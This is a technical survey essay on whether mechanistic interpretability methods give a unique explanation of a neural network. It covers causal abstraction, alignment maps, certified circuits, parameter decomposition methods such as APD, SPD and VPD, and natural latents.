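The circuit-first strategy is to look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then work out what its neurons compute. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the full network's. The interpretation must also be consistent. If we translate some neurons' activations into the algorithm's variables and use the algorithm to compute the next variable, we must get the same value as when we use the network to compute the next neuron's activation and then translate that.

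In the algorithm-first strategy, researchers propose an algorithm and then search for neurons that hold its variables. For example, XOR is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. One algorithm for XOR first computes V, which is 1 if at least one input is 1, and then outputs 1 if V is 1 and the inputs are not both 1. To test whether a group of neurons holds V, researchers run the network on a source input, such as A = B = 0, and record the group's activations. They then run it on a base input, such as A = 1 and B = 0, while holding the group at the recorded values. In the algorithm, setting V to 0 on this base input changes the output from 1 to 0, so the network's output should change in the same way if the group holds V.

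This exchange is called an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of all pairs of base and source inputs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the intervention. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs.

Causal abstraction is the general theory behind this test. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write its central condition as

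τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L_i is the network under an intervention i, H_ω(i) is the algorithm under the matching intervention, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. Running the altered network and translating the result must give the same answer as running the altered algorithm. In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm also has a separate set of neurons.

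### Counting the explanations of small networks

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, and then tried every circuit that its 18 connections allow. They found 85 perfect circuits. On average, each had 535.8 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, which makes about 45,500 in total. For the algorithm-first strategy they tested only two algorithms, and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, with some for each algorithm. (A mapping is minimal if no other perfect mapping extends it.)

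Two explanations count as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons, so the 45,500 explanations are not all different ideas about how to compute XOR. A perfect circuit may also stay perfect when it gains an unneeded connection, and it is then counted again. However, the circuit-first search missed some interpretations because it ignored gates spread over several neurons. The team also held the purpose and the level of detail fixed, which excludes the harmless variety that philosophers call explanatory pluralism.

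Larger networks had more explanations. As each hidden layer grew from two to five neurons, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are, if anything, too low, because the team examined only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components.

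Training a network on more tasks, by contrast, reduced the number of explanations. With three neurons in each hidden layer, the number fell as the network learned more logic gates at once, up to four, and didn't change significantly after that. One likely reason is that a network trained on more tasks has less spare capacity for alternative circuits.

XOR also provides few cases for testing an explanation. There are only 16 pairs of inputs and the output is binary, so a wrong mapping can easily pass by chance. A language model has vastly more possible inputs, so the counts may not apply to it. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility but think anyone who relies on it must show why the problem would disappear.

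They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Enumerating all its circuits was infeasible, so they searched only the last part, which has three layers of three neurons and one output. They found 3,209 valid circuits there. Combining any of these with the complete earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least as many. But these circuits differ only in a tiny final part of the network, and the task is easy. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much explanations of a large network would differ in the parts that do most of the computation.

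### Two accounts of the same neurons

A second XOR network shows where many of the interpretations come from. One of its circuits has two neurons in the second hidden layer, which we call P and Q. The thresholds that Méloux and colleagues list for them imply the following activations.

| Inputs | P | Q | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0.151 to 0.397 | 0.777 to 0.987 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | below 0.151 | above 0.987 | 1 |
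| Both 1 | above 0.397 | below 0.777 | 0 |

To read a neuron as a logic gate, we have to choose a threshold and count any activation above it as 1. With a threshold of 0.151, neuron P is 1 when the inputs are equal, and the output neuron reverses P. With a threshold of 0.987, neuron Q is 1 when the inputs differ, and the output neuron copies Q. Each interpretation explains the output using only one of P and Q, and both fit all four inputs. The same five neurons have 22 other interpretations.

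Some of this variety is artificial. P and Q each have three levels, so reading either as 0 or 1 discards a distinction, and the accounts differ partly in which distinction they discard. A description with three-valued variables could keep all three levels distinct.

But the accounts also differ on what causes the output, and an intervention can test that. If we run the network on two zeros while holding Q at its value for unequal inputs, the output should stay at 0 under the first account and become 1 under the second. The consistency test cannot distinguish the accounts because it uses only runs without interventions.

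Interventions remove many candidates. The circuit-first search of this network produced 114,230 interpretations. In the algorithm-first search, only four of 56 XOR formulas had valid mappings, with 12 mappings in total. The two searches covered different candidates, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. The surviving mappings suggest that both accounts of P and Q are too simple for the full network. Setting either neuron to the value it takes when the inputs are unequal seems to change the output when both inputs are 1, but not when both are 0.

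The four formulas also reduce to two. "A or B, but not both" and "neither both nor none" are the same calculation with 0 and 1 swapped in the intermediate steps, and their mappings use the same neurons. The other two formulas are a similar pair with a redundant check added. Most of the remaining ambiguity is about which neuron holds each value. Either of two neurons in the first layer can hold "A or B", and either P or Q can hold the next step of the longer formulas. The network may simply compute these values twice.

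### Any algorithm in any network

The mappings so far assign variables to neurons, but a feature usually corresponds to a direction that involves many neurons. Researchers therefore first apply an alignment map, an invertible function that turns a layer's activation into new coordinates. They then swap some of the coordinates between two runs, convert the result back into an activation and let the network continue. The alignment map is usually a rotation, trained to maximise agreement with the proposed algorithm.

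Sutter and colleagues proved that if the alignment map may be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
3. At every layer, for each possible output, some activation makes the later layers choose that output without a tie.
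4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in an order that fits the algorithm, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the correct output for every input.

The theorem covers the interventions that researchers normally use, which insert values that some input, or an earlier exchange of the same kind, can produce. Its assumptions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights and unlimited numerical precision almost surely satisfies the second. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, though this seems rare in practice.

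The XOR algorithm with the variable V illustrates the proof. If a layer has two neurons, we can choose an alignment map that sends the activations for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 to (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Either coordinate alone then identifies the input. We can therefore let the first coordinate stand for V, reading 1 as "V is 0" and the other three values as "V is 1", even if the network never computes V.

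Now take 10 as the base input and 00 as the source. Exchanging the first coordinate gives (1, 3), which no input produces. The algorithm outputs 0 after this exchange. Since we have not yet decided which activation corresponds to (1, 3), we can pick an unused one from which the later layers output 0. Doing the same for all 12 mixed pairs gives an IIA of 100%.

The third assumption guarantees that suitable activations exist. Each output has uncountably many of them, while there are only countably many inputs and exchanges, so an unused activation is always available. For longer algorithms, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer, using the spare coordinate to preserve the values of earlier variables.

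The alignment map in this construction is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The network only has to preserve the information in its input and be able to produce every output.

To test whether training can find such maps, Sutter and colleagues used invertible neural networks as alignment maps for Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In each test sentence, one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. IIA reached 100% for models of every size with random weights, although these models cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover this result, because the models violate its fifth assumption.

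Other results show limits on what the maps can do in practice. IIA was low when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the training sentences, so the maps had partly learned facts about particular names. In a task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, no map scored much above 50% for an algorithm that begins by storing the first vector. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their maps. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that training will find it or that a learned map will work on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues argue that generalisation and prediction are the best context for deciding which maps to allow.

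### Rocks and automata

Philosophers encountered the same problem decades earlier. In 1988 Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Chalmers (1996) points out in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that a rock would then implement any such automaton. In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Shagrir mentions that John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him implements the word processor Wordstar.

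We can build the mapping from the system's history. Suppose an automaton moves through the states X, Y, X and Y. Over the same period, a rock passes through four slightly different physical states, r₁ to r₄. If we define X as "r₁ or r₃" and Y as "r₂ or r₄", the rock also moves through X, Y, X and Y.

Chalmers replied that this mapping covers only what actually happened. A system implements an automaton only if it would also have made the right transitions from other states and with other inputs. Chalmers further required the system to divide into parts whose causal relations match those between the components of the automaton's state. This requirement excludes the rock. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the weaker result that over a finite period every open system implements the automaton's trace, the sequence of states in one execution. This is compatible with Chalmers's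 point that a trace is not enough for an implementation.

The first part of this reply does not rule out the alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues construct. Interchange interventions test what would have happened, and the maps pass all of them. *Caio Petroncini's Shortform* identifies a different flaw in the rock mapping. Putnam's mapping depends on knowing the course of the computation, whereas engineers fix the relation between voltages and bits before a computer runs any program. The maps in the theorem fall between these two cases, because they stay the same for all inputs but building them requires already knowing the algorithm's answer after every intervention.

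Chalmers's requirement about parts could still exclude them, since an unrestricted alignment map can mix all the neurons in a layer. But we have to know what the network's parts are to apply the requirement, and a canonical decomposition was supposed to identify those parts.

In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the effect of changing one variable depends on which variables we use to describe a circuit. The circuit takes two pairs of bits. B₁ is 1 if the bits in the first pair are equal, B₂ is 1 if the bits in the second pair are equal, and the output is 1 if B₁ = B₂. We can also describe the same states with D₁, which is the same as B₁, and D₂, which is the final answer computed directly from all four bits. The output then copies D₂. Either pair of variables determines the other, because B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ = D₂. Changing B₁ while holding B₂ fixed changes the output, but changing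 D₁ while holding D₂ fixed does not. Both descriptions fit every fact about the system, but they differ in what it means to change one variable and leave the rest alone.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions does not determine where in the network each variable is. Conditions weaker than Chalmers's may also leave several answers, even if trivial mappings are excluded. Shagrir discusses how one system can implement several automata at once, and asks whether any theory of implementation avoids this.

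### Restricting the maps

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear alignment maps, which rules out many rival explanations. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect IIA only at the end of training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's. The restriction makes sense if features are linear, but the evidence for that is mixed. If a model stores a variable non-linearly, the restriction will rule out the correct explanation along with the false ones.

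Méloux and colleagues found several competing mappings, even though they assigned variables only to groups of individual neurons, without any rotation.

Linear maps can also find variables that the network does not use. Suppose the first of two neurons encodes a property of the input but has no effect on the output, while the second affects the output but is always 0 in normal use. If the base activation is (0, 0) and the source activation is (1, 0), replacing the base's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 with the source's gives (0.5, 0.5). The second neuron is now active, so the output may change, and the diagonal appears to carry the property's effect on the output even though the property has no such effect in normal use.

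*Parasite Features* (2026) uses its title term for cases in which a map links causally unrelated features in a way that mimics a proposed variable. It gives theoretical conditions for such cases and reports experiments that found them with a subclass of linear maps. More flexible maps increased the risk, for instance by making the gender of a sentence's subject seem to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

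*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes three other safeguards. Researchers can require each variable to correspond to a separate part of the system, penalise maps that ignore a real causal influence, and intervene on several variables at once to detect interactions that they would miss by changing one at a time. These safeguards can all rule out rival maps, but according to the paper, they reduce the problem of contrived maps without eliminating it.

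### Penalising complexity

A complexity penalty allows every map but ranks simpler ones higher. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* applies this idea to the rock. A list of consecutive integers can "implement" any computation if we match step N to the integer N, but the mapping then only lists the computation's steps. A useful mapping should leave most of the computation to the system. By that standard, an alignment map that makes a random network solve a language task explains the network poorly, because the map has learned the task.

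In less extreme cases, a penalty ranks rivals instead of removing them. If a linear map reaches 90% IIA and a map with eight layers reaches 100%, either can rank higher, depending on the size of the penalty. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to set it. They compare the problem to an older debate about probes, small models trained to predict a property from a network's activations. A complex probe can learn the property itself, and researchers proposed several ways to measure or limit this without agreeing on one.

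Simplicity did not single out one explanation in the small networks either. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. Minimum-description methods for weights apply a similar penalty to the network's parameters, and they also need a way to choose between explanations that score almost equally.

Comparing a trained model with random networks is more informative than using a penalty alone. If a class of maps reaches 100% on random weights, reaching 100% on a trained model is no evidence that the model has learned the algorithm. Researchers can use the comparison to identify which class of maps is too powerful for the task, but not to decide between two algorithms that both beat the random baseline.

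### Guaranteeing stability

Circuits also depend on the examples that researchers use to find them. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reduces this dependence with a procedure that works with any circuit-finding method. The procedure deletes each example from the dataset with probability p, runs the method on the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit only if the method includes it in more than a share τ of the runs. If the method neither includes nor excludes a component that often, the procedure abstains, and the component stays out.

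To see why the guarantee holds, suppose two datasets differ by r insertions, deletions or substitutions. With probability pʳ, the random deletions remove every example that differs, leaving the same data in both. A component's inclusion rates for the two datasets can therefore differ by at most 1 − pʳ. If the rate is above τ for one dataset, it is above one half for the other as long as pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the team's usual settings for image models, pʳ must be at least 0.55, so the guarantee covers one change (0.6) but not two (0.6² = 0.36), though larger datasets allow stronger guarantees.

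Certified circuits were smaller than those from the underlying methods. For the task of supplying the second person's name, a certified circuit in GPT-2 Small needed 13% of the connections, compared with 30% for the ordinary circuit, and both were perfectly accurate. When Anani and colleagues repeated the search with a different kind of image, the certified circuits usually changed less than the ordinary ones.

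A stable circuit may not be the only one, however. The guarantee applies to one search method at a time, and another method may find a different stable circuit. A method that ignored the data and always returned the same neurons would be perfectly stable. Unstable data also doesn't explain the 85 circuits for XOR, because all of them fit every possible input.

The accuracy figures for images also do not measure circuit error. On one set of difficult photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so they disagreed on at least 87% of the photographs. The circuits could score this high because the team tested each one only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%. The certified circuits may well contain the neurons most relevant to a class, but they do not reproduce what the network does with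 these images. Certification removes unreliable components from the circuits that one method finds, but it does not remove or rank the rival circuits that other methods find.

### Counting equivalent interpretations as one

We can count two explanations as one if they differ only in wording. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The paper's test for equivalence can be run without knowing either interpretation. It creates variants of each network by changing components outside the relevant circuit, which should leave the interpretation intact. It then checks whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network's variants. If they aren't, the two networks probably share an interpretation, and the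 test gives them a score close to 1.

The researchers checked the test on transformers they had programmed by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four of the programs sorted the list and two counted. Variants of the same program had high scores with one another. Different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting programs. On the task of supplying a name, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

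The intermediate score for sorting programs shows that equivalence is a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how much similarity is enough. The definition also depends on which alignment maps we allow. If the interpretation is the circuit itself and only one map is allowed, no other circuit implements it, so each circuit counts as a separate algorithm. If all maps are allowed, every algorithm for a task is equivalent to every other, by a theorem of Sutter and colleagues.

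A sensible intermediate definition of equivalence removes duplicates, such as XOR formulas that differ only by swapping 0 and 1, but it does not remove rival accounts that fit the same network and would not both fit another. The accounts based on P and Q both passed the consistency test in one network, but in a network where Q stayed constant, only the account based on P could explain the output.

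## Using the weights to choose a decomposition

Activations alone do not show what a network does with them, because that depends on the weights of the later layers. Several researchers have therefore proposed using the weights to choose a decomposition, either together with the activations or instead of them.

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a forum post from Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. Suppose every input (x, y) in the training data lies on a complicated curve, but the network processes x and y independently. A dictionary learned from the activations would describe the curve, even though the network doesn't use the curve in any computation.

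The opposite can happen too, when the network uses a direction that does not stand out in the activations. The post's example is a layer that approximates x² with ten neurons. A smaller version needs three, since

ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2)

equals x² for x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The network uses only one direction in the three-dimensional space of activations, the readout direction (1, 2, 2). For these four inputs, the first principal component of the activations lies about 36 degrees away from it. The gradient of the output with respect to the activations is (1, 2, 2) for every input, so anyone who looks at the next layer finds the direction at once. In a real network, thousands of such calculations may overlap in the same neurons, and it is then much harder to tell which directions matter.

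Some readers of the post replied that researchers can find a feature first and then test it by changing it and observing the output. Defenders of the post answered that such tests already rely on the later layers, and that the whole purpose of a decomposition is to work out the model's features from its computations. This seems right, but it counts only against using one layer's activations alone.

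### How far a function determines the weights

If the weights are to settle the choice, it matters how arbitrary the weights are. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, never changes what a network computes. In a ReLU network, one can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. Take a network with two neurons that computes

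3·ReLU(2x − 1) + 4·ReLU(2 − x).

At x = 1 both neurons have activation 1, and the output is 7. Rescaling the first neuron by 10 and the second by ½ gives

0.3·ReLU(20x − 10) + 8·ReLU(1 − 0.5x).

The output is the same for every x, but the activations at x = 1 are now 10 and 0.5. In a squared reconstruction error, the first neuron counts 400 times as much relative to the second as it did in the original network. A dictionary chosen to minimize that error can therefore change even though the function has not.

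Other architectures allow other weight changes that preserve the network's function. *Feature Learning in Wide Neural Networks under μP* (2026) lists reversing the signs of all of a neuron's weights as the one for tanh neurons. A transformer allows rotations of its residual stream. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) concludes that such changes can alter a network's representations without altering its function, but that suitable constraints on the implementation make the geometry of the representations unique again.

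Sussmann proved in 1992 that the function of a tanh network with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons determines its weights, apart from the order and signs of the neurons. Phuong and Lampert proved a related result for some ReLU networks in 2020, with rescaling in place of sign changes. Redundant neurons have to be excluded because when two neurons compute the same quantity, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the function. Outgoing weights of 2 and 3 give the same function as weights of 1 and 4, or as a single neuron with weight 5.

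Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, go further and claim a unique minimal dictionary. They write the output of a layer as

b + v₁φ(g₁) + … + v_kφ(g_k),

where g_j is the quantity that neuron j reads, φ is the nonlinearity and v_j is the vector that the neuron writes. The dictionary is the list of pairs (v_j, g_j) that remains once the redundant neurons are gone. Now take all the networks that one can reach from a minimal ReLU network by reordering, duplicating or rescaling neurons, or by adding neurons whose effects cancel. Yamins and Nayebi prove that every minimal network among them has the same dictionary, up to order and scale. This is a modest result, because these operations only add redundancy that the definition of minimality then removes.

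Yamins and Nayebi's stronger theorem also covers networks outside this class. It implies that almost no function in the families they consider has a second minimal dictionary. The proof assumes general position, which rules out rival networks that keep matching the original as its weights vary. They say this assumption can fail for networks with tied parameters, fixed bottlenecks, or the additional freedoms of residual streams and attention. Transformers have several of these, so the theorem may not apply to the networks that interpretability researchers most want to understand.

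Even where the theorem applies, the entries of this dictionary are neurons, so a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars is a single entry. The theorem may make the list of neurons canonical, but it does not divide a polysemantic neuron or combine neurons that work together.

### Dividing the weights into components

Parameter decomposition tries to do both. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and look for components that add up to it:

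θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

Each component has a value for every weight in the network, so it can involve many neurons and several layers. Braun and colleagues want the components to be faithful, meaning they sum to θ. They also want each input to require as few components as possible, and each component to be simple. They measure simplicity by rank. A rank-one matrix responds to a single input direction and produces output along a single direction, and the rank of any other matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it.

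Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), repeats these steps:

1. Run the network on some inputs and use gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output.
2. Keep the components with the largest contributions, an average of k per input, and run the network again with only their sum as its weights.
3. Adjust the components to reduce three penalties: the difference between the two outputs, the difference between the sum of all components and θ, and an approximation to the total rank of the components in use.

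They tested APD on small networks for which they had an expected answer, including the one that compresses five features into two numbers. Its weight matrix has one column for each feature, and a column matters only when its feature is active. The expected components are therefore five matrices that each keep one column and set the rest to zero. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to break up a matrix, could return at most two components. APD returned all five. Its columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true ones but were about 11% too short.

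In a harder test, a network with 50 neurons approximated the function x + ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 inputs. It used several neurons for each function and each neuron for several functions. APD found a component for every function, although some components also partly computed a second function. When the researchers divided the 50 neurons between two layers, the results were similar but had more errors.

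APD takes a lot of memory and compute because every component is as large as the network. It also needs a value for k, which nobody knows in advance for a real network.

### Testing components by random removal

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed the need to choose k. Their method, SPD, breaks each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, which researchers can later group into full components. A small additional network estimates the causal importance g of each subcomponent for each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

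m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A necessary subcomponent stays intact, while an unimportant one shrinks by a random amount. The output should stay the same whatever the random numbers are, and a penalty on g encourages the method to treat as many subcomponents as possible as unimportant.

The random removals rule out a trivial solution. One could invent a separate component for each training input that produces the right output by itself, then add one more so that they all sum to θ. Every input would then need only one component, but the decomposition would be a lookup table. SPD penalises this because the components for other inputs would remain partly switched on and distort the output.

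SPD is also less sensitive than APD to rescaled neurons. Rescaling changes the size of a rank-one piece but not its rank, and it does not change what the network computes when some pieces are removed. An exact decomposition of the original network therefore becomes an equally good decomposition of the rescaled network. APD lacks this property because its approximation to rank depends on the sizes of the pieces.

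On the network with five features, SPD recovered the columns with a similarity of 1.000 and almost exactly the right lengths. On the network with 100 functions, SPD and APD both divided the weights leading into the 50 neurons into 100 parts, one for each function. They differed on the outgoing weights, which APD divided into about 100 parts and SPD treated as a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that APD's answer came from a poor choice of k. They had not been sure beforehand which answer to expect, so this part of the test had no known answer to check either method against.

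The decomposition SPD finds depends on the strength of the penalty on g. When the penalty was too weak, a single input activated many subcomponents of the incoming weights. When it was too strong, SPD split the outgoing weights into roughly one piece for each function. Too strong a penalty also made the reconstruction worse, so researchers can detect this problem without already knowing the correct decomposition.

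The subcomponents of a larger component are also arbitrary. When Bushnaq and colleagues inserted a two-dimensional identity matrix into the middle of the five-feature network, SPD correctly split it into two rank-one subcomponents. But any two perpendicular directions give a pair of rank-one subcomponents that add up to the identity. If the network always needs both subcomponents, only their sum can be canonical.

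### Decomposing a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a successor called VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Besides removing subcomponents at random, VPD uses an adversary to search for the combination of unimportant subcomponents whose removal does the most damage. It also adds a penalty that favours splitting a subcomponent with two unrelated uses. The penalty for a subcomponent that is important on s tokens is proportional to s·log₂(1 + s). This expression is about 666 for one subcomponent that is important on 100 tokens, and about 567 in total for two that are important on 50 tokens each.

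VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, 205 were necessary for each token. Many have recognisable roles, such as responding to forms of the verb "to be". Subcomponents in the attention layers usually span several heads.

The decomposition is still rough. The model's average prediction loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94 when it runs with only the subcomponents that VPD marks as important for each token. The original model reached that higher loss after about 12% of its training. Removing some combinations of the unimportant subcomponents also changes the model's predictions. The adversary changed them by 0.83 with 20 steps of search and by 25 with 160 steps, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical predictions.

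VPD seems to remove the dependence on dictionary size. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time. By comparison, transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input, used nearly all the latents they had. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the removal tests, which penalise needlessly narrow subcomponents for the same reason they penalise the lookup table.

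But the number of subcomponents can be stable even if the subcomponents themselves differ. The researchers also trained VPD and transcoders with different random seeds and measured the average cosine similarity between each item and its best match in another run.

| Items compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD, directions read | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions written | 0.48 |
| VPD, complete rank-one matrices | 0.28 |
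| VPD, complete matrices before training | 0.01 |
| Transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.81 |

Different runs of VPD agree far more than chance would predict, but much less than different runs of transcoders trained in the usual way. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be a space of equally good decompositions rather than a single set of true mechanisms. The disagreement could also come from imperfect training, as it partly does for sparse autoencoders. Either way, the experiment does not support the idea that VPD has found a canonical decomposition.

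### The measure of simplicity

The criteria can also prefer the wrong parts when training is perfect. Suppose one coordinate of an activation is 1 for blue and −1 for red, another is 1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and the last layer copies both to the output. The obvious decomposition has one component that copies the colour and one that copies the shape, and every input needs both. But the layer's weight matrix is the identity, which also equals the sum of

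½ [1 1; 1 1] and ½ [1 −1; −1 1],

where a semicolon separates the rows. The left-hand matrix copies blue squares and red circles perfectly and returns zero for red squares and blue circles. The right-hand matrix does the reverse. Each input now needs only one component, and removing any amount of the other has no effect. Both decompositions add up to the weights and consist of rank-one matrices, so the criteria favour the mixed one, although the output keeps colour and shape separate.

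The preference depends on the data. If more than half of the inputs had a colour but no shape, or a shape but no colour, the obvious decomposition would need fewer components on average, even though the weights would be the same. A parameter decomposition therefore depends on the dataset, as a sparse autoencoder does, because "few components per input" is only defined for a given set of inputs.

Researchers must also judge how strictly to require that unimportant components have no effect. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each add an error of 0.001 to the output, with random signs. The errors mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.1. An adversary that removes the circuits with negative errors raises the total to about 5. By the strictest standard, all 10,000 circuits are important, which would rule out many short descriptions that seem reasonable. Bushnaq and colleagues have no general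 answer but suggest requiring robustness to the removals that researchers are likely to make in practice.

Braun and colleagues justify their criteria by the minimum description length principle, under which the best description of data is the shortest. Length is measured in bits, so it depends on how complex the components are as well as how many are in use. Applying the principle requires choosing what to describe. Sparse autoencoders are designed to give short descriptions of activations, and VPD is designed to give short descriptions of the weights that matter for each input. Researchers ultimately want a short description of the computation, but Bushnaq and colleagues say that nobody has a principled general measure of how simple a component's computation is. They regard rank and their frequency penalty as stand-ins for one.

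The grouping of VPD's subcomponents shows how much can depend on such a measure. If a grouping has k components, and component i has rank rᵢ and is important on sᵢ tokens, its cost is the sum over all components of

sᵢ(log₂k + αrᵢ).

The first term is the length of the component's name, counted each time the network uses it, and the second is the length of the description of its contents. Merging components means fewer names, but both parts must then be described even when the network uses only one. For two equally common rank-one components out of about 10,000, merging shortens the total description if the chance that one is important when the other is exceeds α/(α + 6.6), which is about 13% for α = 1 and 60% for α = 10. If that chance is 30%, the two subcomponents belong to one mechanism when α = 1 and to two when α = 10. The weights do not determine α, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not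 tune it carefully, since most subcomponents made sense without any grouping.

Using the weights removes some of the arbitrariness. It gives researchers a reason to leave out patterns that the network does not use, and the removal tests seem to stop a larger dictionary from dividing the same mechanism indefinitely. Most of the remaining choice is in how to measure simplicity and which data to use. To show that a decomposition is canonical, researchers would need to justify both choices on grounds other than their own preferences, or prove that every reasonable choice leads to the same parts. The results for different seeds and penalties give little reason to expect such a proof for the current methods.

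## Concepts that different observers must share

Researchers choose criteria such as sparsity limits, dictionary sizes and measures of simplicity. Some researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners, look for a criterion in the data instead. If every good model of the same data must contain a certain concept, that concept does not depend on anyone's preferences.

### Natural latents

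Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two observers, Alice and Bob. They make the same predictions about two pieces of data, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. (In statistics, a latent variable is an unobserved quantity in a model. It is not the same thing as a latent of a sparse autoencoder.) Alice wants to know when her variable must be a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses. The answer is that hers must be a natural latent, a variable Λ that satisfies two conditions:

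- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- Redundancy: X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ by themselves, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to being a concept that different observers must share. Observers can measure it from either of two distant regions, and once they know it, the molecules in one region provide almost no further information about those in the other.

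To prove uniqueness, suppose that Λ satisfies mediation and that another variable Λ′ satisfies redundancy. Given Λ, anything one can compute from X₁ is independent of anything one can compute from X₂. Since one can compute Λ′ from either, Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ. If Λ′ has some value with probability p given Λ, then p = p × p, so p is 0 or 1. Λ′ therefore has only one possible value for each value of Λ, so it is a function of Λ.

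A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy, so any two natural latents of the same data are functions of each other. Alice's natural latent is a function of Bob's variable even if his satisfies only mediation. No other kind of variable gives her this guarantee, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂, each of which trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

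A natural latent is therefore canonical in the mathematician's sense, but only relative to a division of the data into parts. Suppose the data are four bits a, a, b and b, where a and b are independent coin flips, and we divide them into two parts. If each part contains one a and one b, the natural latent is the pair (a, b). If one part contains both copies of a and the other contains both copies of b, the parts share no information and the natural latent is a constant.

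The theorem also determines only what information the natural latent carries, not how to divide that information into features. In the first case, one could describe the same natural latent by a and b, or by a and a bit that records whether a and b are equal.

### A coin of unknown bias

Real data seldom satisfy the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. Write H(A|B) for the average number of bits needed to specify A when B is known. The mediation error ε_med is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known, written I(X₁; X₂|Λ). The redundancy error ε_red is the larger of H(Λ′|X₁) and H(Λ′|X₂). The approximate theorem is

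H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

As *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* shows, the theorem has a short proof in terms of entropy. One way to write it uses two inequalities:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′; X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁)

I(Λ′; X₁|Λ) ≤ I(X₂; X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₂)

The first splits the uncertainty about Λ′ into the part that X₁ resolves and the part that remains. The second holds because any information that Λ′ shares with X₁ beyond Λ is either also in X₂ or is information about Λ′ that X₂ lacks. Substituting the second into the first gives the theorem.

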